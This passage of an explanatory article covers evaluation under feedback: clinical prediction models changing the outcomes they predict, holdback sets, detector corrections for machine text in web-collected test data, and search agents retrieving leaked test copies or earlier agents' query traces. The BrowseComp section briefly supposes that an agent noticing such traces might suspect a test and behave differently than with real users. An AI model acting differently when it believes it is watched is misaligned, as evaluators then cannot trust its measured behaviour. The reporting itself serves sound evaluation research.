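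An AUROC of 0.24 is far worse than guessing. If treatment saves almost every flagged patient, nearly all the remaining bad outcomes are among patients with low predicted risk, so the model appears to rank patients backwards. Few real treatments work that well, but a smaller drop in AUROC could still lead a hospital to retrain or abandon a useful model.

### When a harmful model still looks accurate

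Measured accuracy can also hold steady or rise because patients are doing worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A medical centre that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a better prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the people it would have helped.

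Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. The new policy leads to 20 more deaths over the six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen, under these conditions:

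- The treatment, the outcome and the one patient characteristic that the model uses each have only two possible values.
- Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, they treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which means that they treat one group and not the other.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.
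- Both outcomes occur in both groups, before and after deployment.

A deployment is self-fulfilling if AUROC stays the same or rises. This is certain to happen if treatment does not lower the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, while AUROC is certain to fall if treatment lowers that probability in both. If treatment raises the probability in one group and lowers it in the other, either result is possible. A deployment is harmful if it makes the expected outcome worse for a group. This happens exactly when doctors stop treating a group that benefits from treatment or start treating a group that treatment harms.

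A model can therefore meet both definitions if doctors used to give a beneficial treatment to everyone and now reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. The model's accuracy before deployment does not affect either result, so a good validation study does not rule this out.

The meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Patients treated now | Patients treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
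|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The hospital example belongs in the last row, where a fall is a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments and advise against relying on it for new ones. They haven't extended the proof to models with many inputs or to hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, which describes most real cases.

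Calibration has a similar problem. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. The same paper proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then in every group either the treatment policy stayed the same or the change had no effect on outcomes. A model that was calibrated before deployment will therefore lose its calibration if it changes outcomes, whether it helps or harms patients. In the radiotherapy example, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours is 20% instead of the predicted 40%. In the hospital example, deterioration among flagged patients is also 20% instead of the predicted 40%. The calibration error is the same size, although the first model led to deaths and the second kept 40 patients from deteriorating.

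An evaluator therefore has to look at treatments and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients with those of the other clinicians.

### Scoring only untreated patients

An evaluator might score the model only on untreated patients, because their outcomes show what happens without treatment. Suppose the doctors in the hospital example treat 150 of the 200 flagged patients, chosen at random. Twenty of the other 50 deteriorate, which gives the correct precision of 40%. Sensitivity comes out too low, at 50%, because the untreated patients who deteriorate include 20 whom the model flagged and 20 whom it didn't. Inverse propensity scoring corrects this by counting each untreated flagged patient as four, since flagged patients had a one in four chance of going untreated. Sensitivity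 then returns to 80 out of 100.

But doctors don't choose patients at random. If they treat the ones who look sickest, perhaps only 10 of the remaining 50 will deteriorate. Precision is then 20% and the weighted sensitivity is 67%. Both are slightly further from the truth than the 22.5% and 69% the evaluator would get by scoring all the patients without correction. Weighting works only if the records contain everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes, an assumption called conditional exchangeability. It also requires every type of patient to have some chance of going untreated. If doctors trust the model enough to treat everyone it flags, no weights can recover its precision.

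In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) avoid weights by looking for changes over time. They follow untreated patients and check whether the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk has shifted. The method adds up the differences between expected and observed outcomes, then raises an alarm when the total is larger than chance would explain.

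This works if conditional exchangeability holds among patients with the same predicted risk. It also works if untreated patients differ from the rest in ways that the records miss, provided that the difference stays constant. In the last example, 20% of untreated flagged patients deteriorate, but 40% of all flagged patients would deteriorate if nobody treated them. If the rate among untreated flagged patients rises to 30%, the evaluator can infer that the rate for all flagged patients without treatment has also risen by 10 points, even without knowing that it started at 40%.

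However, the constant difference may disappear just as the model becomes unreliable, because doctors who suspect a problem may pay more attention to other signs when deciding whom to treat. In one simulation, this change coincided with the model's decline and cut the method's power to detect the decline by 30%. The researchers think such an exact coincidence is unlikely. Heavy reliance on the model was also a problem when risks had changed mainly among high-risk patients, because very few of them remained untreated.

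The readmission study by Feng and colleagues compares six monitoring procedures, which combine three targets with either randomised or ordinary treatment data. An evaluator can monitor the model's overall predictive values, its predictive values in chosen subgroups, or whether its predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup. Monitoring the third target was consistently the best way to detect simulated declines and needs no weights, but an alarm may come from a small subgroup for which the model was never accurate. Randomising treatment sped up detection if the decline affected predictions for the treatment that doctors chose less often, but slowed it if the decline affected predictions for the other treatment.

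Monitoring the raw predictive values detected a decline fastest when the decline affected all patients, but only because measured precision had already dropped when the model went live. In other cases it was among the slowest methods.

### Adding back the outcomes that treatment prevented

These monitoring methods can raise an alarm but don't estimate how accurate the model is. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that does. In terms of patient numbers, it amounts to:

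corrected precision = measured precision + (outcomes prevented / patients flagged)

corrected sensitivity = 1 − missed outcomes / (recorded outcomes + outcomes prevented)

In the hospital example, treatment prevented 40 deteriorations. Corrected precision is 20% + 40/200, or 40%, and corrected sensitivity is 1 − 20/(60 + 40), or 80%.

To calculate how many deteriorations the model prevented, the evaluator needs a separate estimate of how well the treatment works. The evaluator multiplies the number of patients treated after deployment by the average reduction in their risk, then subtracts the same product for an equally large group from before deployment. If the hospital treated nobody before and now treats 200 patients, each with an average reduction of 20 percentage points, the model prevented 40 deteriorations. If the evaluator underestimates the reduction as 15 points, the corrected precision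 is 35%. This error matters less if the model changes who receives treatment but not how many, as might happen in an intensive care unit that is always full.

In a simulation of a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, even when measured precision was about 65% below its true value. But the method assumes that the model affects doctors only through its alerts. If doctors also see the predicted risks behind the alerts and pay less attention to patients with low ones, the model also changes some outcomes among unflagged patients. The method is also limited to yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay.

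### Silent trials before release

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the staff who treat them don't see the output. The predictions can't affect the outcomes, so the trial produces an independent test set. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes such a trial at Stanford Health Care, in which 12 models predicted whether a laboratory result would be abnormal. Each model ran when a clinician signed the order for the test. The trial lasted five weeks and cost less than $300 in cloud computing, though it also needed staff to connect the models to the hospital's systems.

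All 12 models had a lower AUROC in the trial than on historical data. The average drop was about 0.05, with the smallest for calcium (0.80 to 0.79) and the largest for sodium (0.79 to 0.71). Feedback from these models can't explain the difference, because no clinician had seen their output. The researchers suggest that the data may have changed over time, that some information in the historical records wasn't available to the live models in time, and that the two data sources didn't match perfectly.

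Without the trial, an evaluator who found the same drop after release might have attributed it to successful treatment. A silent trial therefore gives a much better baseline for later monitoring than a test on old records. But it can't show how doctors will respond to the model, and its results become outdated. It also doesn't remove the influence of an older model that doctors are already using.

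### Updating a risk score that doctors already see

Scotland's health service faced this last problem with SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. General practitioners (GPs) can look up a patient's score and offer extra care. The third version came into use in 2012–13, and the health service calculates it every month for almost the whole population. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth version, trained on records from 2013 to 2018. GPs could see the third version's scores throughout that period.

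Suppose a patient's risk is 60% under ordinary care, the third version shows 60%, and the GP arranges extra follow-up that lowers the risk to 40%. A new model trained on such patients learns to predict 40%. If it replaces the old one, GPs may offer these patients less follow-up, which would raise the risk back towards 60%. Repeating this at each update can make the error grow.

Liley and colleagues proposed showing GPs whichever of the two scores is higher. The patient in this example would keep the 60% score. They accepted a slight loss of AUROC and calibration to avoid underestimating risk. But if someone's risk has fallen since 2012 for reasons unrelated to SPARRA, the GP will still see the old, higher score.

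The same issue affects the comparison between the two versions. The fourth version had an AUROC of 0.799 and the third had 0.781. The fourth version's list of the 50,000 highest-risk people also included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the third version's list did. But if GPs prevented some admissions among people with high scores on the third version, the evaluation counted those scores as mistakes. At least part of the improvement could therefore come from contaminated data. Nobody can say how much, because every GP caring for this population could access the old scores.

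### How many patients to hold back

A holdback group, which the medical literature calls a holdout set, would supply the missing comparison. Doctors receive no risk scores for patients in this group but can still give them all the usual treatments. An evaluator can still calculate the scores privately and compare them with the patients' outcomes. The group has to be chosen in advance. Patients who had a score but went untreated are no substitute, since doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them.

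Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large the group should be if its data will train the next version of the model. They minimise:

total cost = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

*N* is the number of patients, and *n* is the number held back from receiving a risk score. *k*₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, which could be the rate of a disease. *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost per patient with a score trained on the *n* people held back. That group needs to be large enough to produce an accurate score for everyone else, but enlarging it leaves more people without one.

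Their worked example is ASPRE, a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume 80,000 pregnancies a year, an update every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women at highest risk. Of the 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best number to hold back was 10,271, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how accuracy improves with more data, gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little. It is safer to hold back slightly too many people than too few, because the number of cases can rise steeply if the new score has too little training data.

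These numbers are only illustrative because the researchers didn't have the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy depends on *n*. In their text, aspirin lowers the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but in their formula it lowers the risk to 37%. The general pattern is more useful. If a model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, the best size for the held-back group grows with the square root of the population. A country with four times as many patients would hold back twice as many people, which is half as large a share.

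A group used only for evaluation can be a different size. In the hospital example, estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes about 256 patients who deteriorate, which requires a holdback group of about 2,560. The model would have flagged about 205 of those 256 patients. Treatment would have kept about 100 of them from deteriorating, and few hospitals would accept that much avoidable harm to measure a model's accuracy.

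### Whether it is right to withhold a useful prediction

Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a model, withholding its output from a holdback group may put those patients at risk or unfairly reduce their care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to hold anyone back can do more harm, because all patients then depend on a score that becomes less accurate. They prove that, in a large enough population, a holdback group leads to lower total costs than never updating the model or retraining it on contaminated data. The proof assumes that risks keep changing and that nobody can work out exactly how the score altered treatment. A hospital with detailed treatment records and a good estimate of the treatment's effect may be able to work this out and correct the data instead.

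Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that whether a holdback group is acceptable depends on what the model predicts. They think one could be acceptable for SPARRA, because an emergency admission within a year is rarely imminent and the score is one of many things a GP considers. They reject the idea for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its estimate of a hospital patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. A missed warning could be fatal, and the patients may be too ill to give meaningful consent.

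Consent is difficult even when the risk is low. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Choosing people at random without asking avoids that bias but could damage trust in the health service. A compromise is to randomise whole GP practices or hospitals. Patients at the same practice then receive the same standard of care, although care will differ between areas and the chosen practices may not be typical.

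Clinical trials usually rely on equipoise, real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that equipoise can exist only when a model is new. If doctors already know that the model helps, withholding it makes some patients worse off, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it. This is a strong argument for introducing a model in stages, starting with randomly chosen practices. The practices still waiting form a holdback group while nobody knows whether the model would help their patients. For a model like the sepsis one, a silent trial before release is easier to defend than withholding warnings later. The correction for prevented outcomes can't be used to evaluate such a model after release, because it doesn't yet handle repeated predictions for the same patient.

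### When the decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome

Sometimes acting on a prediction means that no label is recorded. Feng and colleagues mention a long-standing medical version of this problem, verification bias, in which a test result influences who gets a definitive check such as a biopsy. Corbin and colleagues expect the same problem with their laboratory models. If doctors use the models to skip tests with predictable results, the hospital will never record the results that the models were most likely to get right.

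In fraud screening, a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Suppose a model blocks 1,000 of 100,000 payments, and 200 of the approved payments turn out to be fraudulent. If the bank counts only confirmed fraud, the model appears to have caught none of it. If the bank counts every blocked payment as fraud, the model's precision is 100% by definition.

The bank can correct for this by letting through a small random share of the payments the model would have blocked. If it releases 5% of them, or 50 payments, and 30 prove fraudulent, each released payment represents 20 that the model flagged. The model's estimated precision is then 60%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. It flagged an estimated 600 of 800 frauds, or 75%, along with about 400 honest payments.

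To get this information, the bank lets through 30 frauds that it would otherwise have stopped. It can reduce the loss by releasing small payments more often than large ones, as long as it logs each payment's probability of release and weights the results accordingly.

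## Test data collected from the web

Someone who collects test data from the web usually has no record of which text a model wrote, whereas a bank knows which payments its model blocked and a hospital knows which patients had a risk score. It is rarely possible to tell from a web page whether a model wrote it, so the evaluator has to estimate how much of the collected text came from models, remove what they can, and work out how much the rest could change a score.

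### How much of the web is machine text

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives public web pages. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a detector that estimates the extent to which AI wrote or edited a text. They report that 10% of the July 2026 sample showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

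The two figures are compatible because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Assuming no older page contains machine text, both figures hold if about 29% of all pages are new (10/35). But only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center notes that these aren't a random subset. The 35% therefore describes dated pages, not everything published since 2022.

Other studies give shares from about 20% to 50%, mostly because they count different things.

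| Study | What it counts | Machine-text share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | 10% | July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with enough text | 24% | August 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | 35% | Mid-2025 |
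| Graphite | Newly published English articles and lists | About 50% | Since early 2025 |
| He and Govindan | English websites made up mostly of machine text | 21% | January–July 2026 |

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, used the oldest archived copy of each sampled page. Its 35% figure is therefore the share of pages published in a given month that AI wrote or helped to write, not the share a reader would find online.

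Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* describes a 2025 study by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, of 65,000 web articles and lists published between January 2020 and May 2025. The share that an AI detector classed as mainly AI-generated rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch, and from late 2024 it was about half of new articles. Graphite repeated the study with three different detectors in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* and found that the share had stayed at roughly 50% since early 2025. Graphite looked only at articles and lists with a publication date, which leaves out shop pages, home pages and most of the older web.

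*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that 13.6% of the sites Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025 consisted mostly of machine text. Graphite found a similar share, 14%, among articles that ranked in Google Search. An evaluator who collects pages through a search engine may therefore get less machine text than one who samples new articles at random.

The largest study's results are harder to reconcile with Pew's. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages. They estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages contained machine-generated text in August 2026. That is over three times Pew's share a month earlier, although both teams used Open Pangram.

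Part of the difference comes from Visokay and colleagues excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which made up 42% of archived pages. Even if none of these pages contained machine text, including them would lower the 32.8% only to about 19%. The teams also extracted the text differently and chose their own thresholds for flagging a page. Visokay and colleagues' setup flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, while Pew's flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew's setup may therefore have flagged fewer human-written pages by mistake but also missed more machine text.

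The two studies agree on which domains contain the most machine text.

| Domain | Flagged by Pew's detector, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Visokay and colleagues also found less machine text on sites that many other important sites link to. The share was 11.6% in the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and 27.5% in the least-connected group, which is mostly small businesses and personal sites. Since January 2025 the overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year, so an estimate from last year may already be badly out of date.

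An evaluator should therefore look for a figure based on pages like the ones they collected. For new English articles, 35–50% is a more realistic starting point than 10%, while for old government pages even 5% would probably be too high.

### Correcting a share for detector error

A detector flags some human text and misses some machine text. Let *p* be the share of pages it flags, *m* the true share of machine text, *S* the detector's sensitivity (the share of machine text that it flags) and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of human text that it flags). The flagged pages are a mixture of correct and incorrect flags:

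*p* = *mS* + (1 − *m*)*f*

Solving for *m* gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*m* = (*p* − *f*) / (*S* − *f*)

In Pew's data, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages in 2026 (*p*) and about 1.07% in 2021 and 2022 (*f*), when there was very little machine text to find. A starting estimate of sensitivity (*S*) comes from tests published by Pangram, the detector's maker, in which the detector missed up to 6.2% of AI-written texts, depending on the dataset. The worst result gives an *S* of 93.8% and a corrected share of (9.35 − 1.07) / (93.8 − 1.07), or 8.9%.

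Independent tests suggest a lower sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught only 72% of the AI-written text in RAID, a benchmark that contains text by many different models. Using that figure raises the corrected share to 11.7%. Neither sensitivity figure was measured at Pew's exact threshold, so the true share could lie outside this range. The sample of about 41,000 .com pages gives the raw share a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points, so measuring sensitivity better would improve the estimate much more than sampling more pages.

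The false-positive rate also has to come from pages similar to those being tested. Pew's detector flagged 1.03% of .edu pages in 2026, so subtracting the false-positive rate for .com pages, 1.07%, would give a negative share. The detector flagged only about 0.5% of .edu pages in 2021 and 2022. Using that rate gives a corrected share of 0.5–0.7%, though this estimate rests on just 16 flagged pages.

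Visokay and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of the human-written English text in a benchmark. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors tended to cluster on the same sites, perhaps because the detector was reacting to page templates. An evaluator who assumed that the 1% rate also held for web pages would have mistaken thousands of old human-written pages for machine text.

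To check whether some of those old pages really contained machine text, the researchers ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Correcting for detector errors matters less when the share of AI-written articles is high. The detector in Graphite's 2025 study had a false-positive rate of 4.2% and missed 0.6% of AI-written articles, so if it flags 50% of articles, the corrected share is 48%. However, Graphite measured the miss rate on articles it had generated with GPT-4o. If the detector caught only 80% of AI-written articles from other sources, the corrected share would be 60%.

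Correcting the overall share doesn't reveal which pages the detector got wrong. He and Govindan give an example in which 5% of sites consist mostly of machine text, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the human-written sites. About one in six flagged sites would then be human-written. They reduced such errors by combining a detector's scores for 15 pages from each site. On sites of known origin, this method wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written ones and missed about 2% of the mostly machine-written ones. It can't label a site with too few suitable pages, and free detectors often miss text by the newest models, so the researchers treat their 21% estimate as a lower bound.

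### What a filter leaves behind

An evaluator can also use a detector to remove machine text before building a test set. The share that remains is:

*m*(1 − *S*) / [*m*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 35% of the pool is machine-written, and the filter catches 90% of that text but wrongly removes 1% of the human-written text. Out of 1,000 items, it removes 315 of the 350 machine-written ones and about 6 of the 650 human-written ones. Of the 679 items left, 35 are machine-written, or about 5%. If the filter caught only 72% of the machine-written text, that share would be 13%. To get the share below 1%, the filter would need to catch over 98%.

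Pangram's *model card* gives its commercial Pangram 3.3 a miss rate of 0.93% on a sample of RAID, which would leave about 0.5% machine text in this example. However, Visokay and colleagues' results imply that a newer version, Pangram 4, missed about 13% of the RAID texts they used. One sample may have been harder than the other, but an evaluator should still test the filter on text like their own, including output from the latest models, before relying on the maker's figure.

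Adding a second filter helps less than it would if the two detectors' misses were independent, because text that one detector misses is more likely to get past another. If two detectors each missed 10% of machine text independently, both would miss only 1% of it, and about 0.5% of the filtered pool would be machine text. Visokay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the misses of two quite different detectors on RAID. At that correlation, both would miss about 3.4% of machine text, and nearly 2% of the pool would be machine text. For two detectors from the same company, the correlation was 0.43, so an evaluator who wants a second filter should choose one that works differently.

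A filter can also make the human text less representative. Visokay and colleagues found a 28.5% false-positive rate on bilingual pages, and a filter with that rate would discard over a quarter of the human-written ones. He and Govindan's detector flagged a site that hosts the Bible, probably because language models memorise widely copied text, which makes it as predictable to them as their own output. The evaluator should check a random sample of the removed items as well as the ones that remain.

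### How machine text can change a score

Machine-generated text does the most obvious damage when it is used as the reference answer. Google researchers described a version of this problem in 2011, when machine-translated pages were appearing among the texts they collected as examples of translation.

Suppose an evaluator collects news articles and tests how closely two models can reproduce their headlines. Each model matches 40% of the words in headlines written by people. On headlines written by a third model related to the first, the first model matches 70% and the second 50%. If the third model wrote 35% of the headlines, the first model scores 50.5% and the second 43.5%, although both match human headlines equally well. The filter described above reduces the gap to about 1 point, which may still be enough to decide which model ranks first on a crowded leaderboard.

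Machine text can also make a test easier. Many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to produce predictable words. This predictability also affects tests that score a model by how well it predicts web text. Suppose a model's average prediction loss is 3.0 on human text and 2.0 on machine text. If the machine share of the test rises from 5% to 35%, the average loss falls from 2.95 to 2.65, and perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss, falls from 19 to 14. The unchanged model would appear to have improved by about a quarter.

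Test items may also become more alike. Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar web pages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity was 0.070 among AI-written or AI-assisted pages, 33% higher than the 0.053 among other pages, though both groups were still very varied. The AI text was also much more positive in tone, so a test of sentiment classification could end up with too few negative examples. They found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of factual errors.

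He and Govindan report that many sites consisting mostly of machine-generated text share an owner. A thousand pages from ten such owners may contain little more information than a few dozen independent pages. An evaluator should therefore limit the number of pages from each owner and calculate the standard error by owner instead of by page.

None of these studies was designed to measure how machine text on the web changes a model's test score, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from two narrower experiments, neither of which used web pages. They suggest that the effect depends heavily on where the machine text appears. AI-written summaries in the hospital records barely changed the scores in Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci's study, but Llama scored much higher in Schroeder and colleagues' study when GPT-4's labels served as the correct answers.

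Evaluators can measure the effect on their own test quite cheaply:

1. Take a few hundred items whose reference answers certainly come from people.
2. Ask each of several models to write a second set of answers.
3. Score every model under test against the human answers and against each machine-written set.
4. Multiply the change in the gap between two models by the estimated share of machine text left in the real test set.

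If a model's lead grows by 20 points when the reference answers are machine-written, and 5% of a test set's reference answers are machine-written, about 1 point of its lead on that test set is suspect. This estimate is rough, because the experiment that measured the 20-point growth may not have used the models that wrote the text on the web.

Comparing scores on flagged and unflagged items from the original test is less informative, because flagged items may cover different subjects or be easier for unrelated reasons. But if one model leads only on flagged items, the evaluator has good reason to check those items' references by hand.

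### Agents that search during a test

Many tests now ask a model to use a search engine to find an answer on the live web. The test questions are often on the web too, sometimes with their answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its title for cases in which an agent's search returns clues from the test itself.

Researchers at Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity in May and June 2025. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and checked whether any was a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. They also did so for about 1% of questions in SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and for 1.9–4.2% of attempts at GPQA, which contains advanced science questions.

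On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the affected questions than on the rest, and another's was about 20 points higher. The affected questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. On GPQA, the agents did no better on affected questions than on others, but blocking the site still lowered one agent's accuracy on the affected questions.

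If the 15% is a difference in percentage points, the copies added about half a point (3.4% of 15) to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. That is almost a quarter of the 2.2-point gap the researchers cite between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

The true effect could be larger, because the check covered only one site. Han and colleagues also limited the agents to pages from before each test's release, which lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA further below their normal level. Some of the newer pages may have contained answers from the tests, but others may have been legitimate sources. Pages without a recorded date could also get past the date filter.

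The results don't apply equally to every agent. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. The researchers suspected that those agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews, though current tools may be able to.

#### Traces left by earlier agents

Search-time contamination is a kind of leakage, because an online copy of a test can mislead an evaluator the first time anyone runs the test. But agents can also create feedback by changing the web while they search. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that some commercial sites automatically turn search queries into permanent pages, which search engines can index. The company noticed this while running BrowseComp, a test with 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online.

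An agent's search queries often contain its current theory about the answer or part of the question. A later agent with the same question is likely to search for similar words and may find pages that recorded the earlier queries. One of Anthropic's agents recognised such pages as traces of other agents that had worked on the same question.

Such traces could save a later agent time if the earlier agent guessed well, but could mislead it if the guess was bad. They could also make the later agent suspect that it is being tested, and it might then behave differently than it would with a real user. Anthropic's report doesn't establish how much these effects change scores.

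Traces can still make a comparison between models unfair. If one company tests its agent in January and another uses the same questions in June, the second agent searches a web that contains more traces. Repeated runs of the same agent aren't fully independent, because the first can influence the second. An evaluator can reduce the problem by testing all the agents at the same time, though agents that finish early may still leave traces for slower ones to find. Randomising the order of each agent's questions would stop any one agent from always going last.

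#### How to correct a score after a leak

An evaluator who discovers that an agent solved a question in an unintended way can mark the answer wrong or run the question again with the source blocked, and the choice can affect the score. Anthropic found 11 such cases in the BrowseComp results of a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score from 86.81% to about 85.9%. When Anthropic ran the questions again, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the corrected score was 86.57%.

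For a single agent, Anthropic marked three newly discovered cases wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This was cautious, because the agent might have answered some of them correctly anyway. The same policy lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score more, from 74.72% to 74.01%, because Anthropic marked nine of its answers wrong. These corrections concern unintended solutions in general and don't measure the effect of query traces. They also cover only the cases that Anthropic's checks detected.

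### Frozen pages, blocked sites or fresh questions

An evaluator can avoid the live web by giving every agent the same saved collection of pages. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, provides one with 100,195 documents for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. Nothing an agent types can add a page to this collection, and nobody can change the search engine between tests.

Keeping the search engine fixed is important because it affects the agent's score. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a standard keyword search, 70.1% with a search tool based on a neural network, and 59.9% with live Google search. On the live web, an evaluator could easily mistake an unannounced change to the search engine for progress by the agent.

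A model influenced what went into the collection. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported the answer. They dropped 124 questions because o3 returned no usable evidence, 137 because they couldn't save every page it cited, and 175 after human checks. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours on the checks and on looking for missing evidence. To make the search realistic, the researchers then added pages that looked relevant but didn't support the answer.

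The same collection was later used to test o3, after the questions o3 couldn't find evidence for had been removed. The test may therefore be a little easier for o3 and similar models than a random selection of BrowseComp questions. Builders of future test sets could avoid this by using several unrelated models to find evidence and having people search for the pages that all the models miss.

A frozen collection also doesn't stop a model from having seen the questions in training, and it gradually becomes a poor guide to how an agent would handle the current web. It is far smaller than the web, so an agent that can find the right page among 100,000 might not find it among billions.

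| Approach | Protects against | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen collection | New copies of the test, query traces and changes to the search engine | The model may remember the answers, and the pages become outdated |
| Blocked sites | Known copies of the test | Copies and traces appear at addresses that nobody has blocked |
| Fresh questions | Memorised answers, and copies and traces from earlier tests | Writing them is expensive, and each round may differ in difficulty |

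Blocking sites is the easiest option and makes sense for any test on the live web. But it didn't fully solve the problem for Anthropic, because an agent's query can produce a page at an address that isn't on any list. Evaluators should also keep a complete record of the pages each agent retrieved, to search when they learn of a new leak. If they publish this record, they should leave out the questions and answers, because Han and colleagues warn that sharing agents' search logs can itself spread a test to new places.

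A run without search is a useful baseline. If an agent scores almost as well with search switched off, as Han and colleagues found on GPQA, the test is a poor measure of how well it searches, and blocking more sites would do little to improve that measure.

A frozen collection is usually the best choice for comparing agents, since every agent faces the same conditions. Fresh questions are better for estimating how well an agent works on the live web, but they are fully fresh only once, because the first run can leave traces and may send the questions to several outside companies.

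An evaluator with enough questions can use this fact to test for feedback by setting aside a random half of them, using only the other half for a year, and then running a new agent on both halves. If the new agent does better on the used half, earlier tests have probably affected the result. With 600 questions in each half and an accuracy of around 80%, the difference has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the comparison would reliably detect an effect of about 6.5 points but not the half-point effect estimated for Humanity's Last Exam. The reserved questions can be used this way only once, so the evaluator should save them until a decision depends on the answer.

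## Watermarks, labels and archives for published text

A text detector estimates from a page's style whether a model wrote it. Provenance, meaning evidence of where data came from and what part a model had in making it, can be more direct. A developer can mark a model's output as the model generates it, and an archive can show that a page existed before the model did.

### Google's watermark for its own translations

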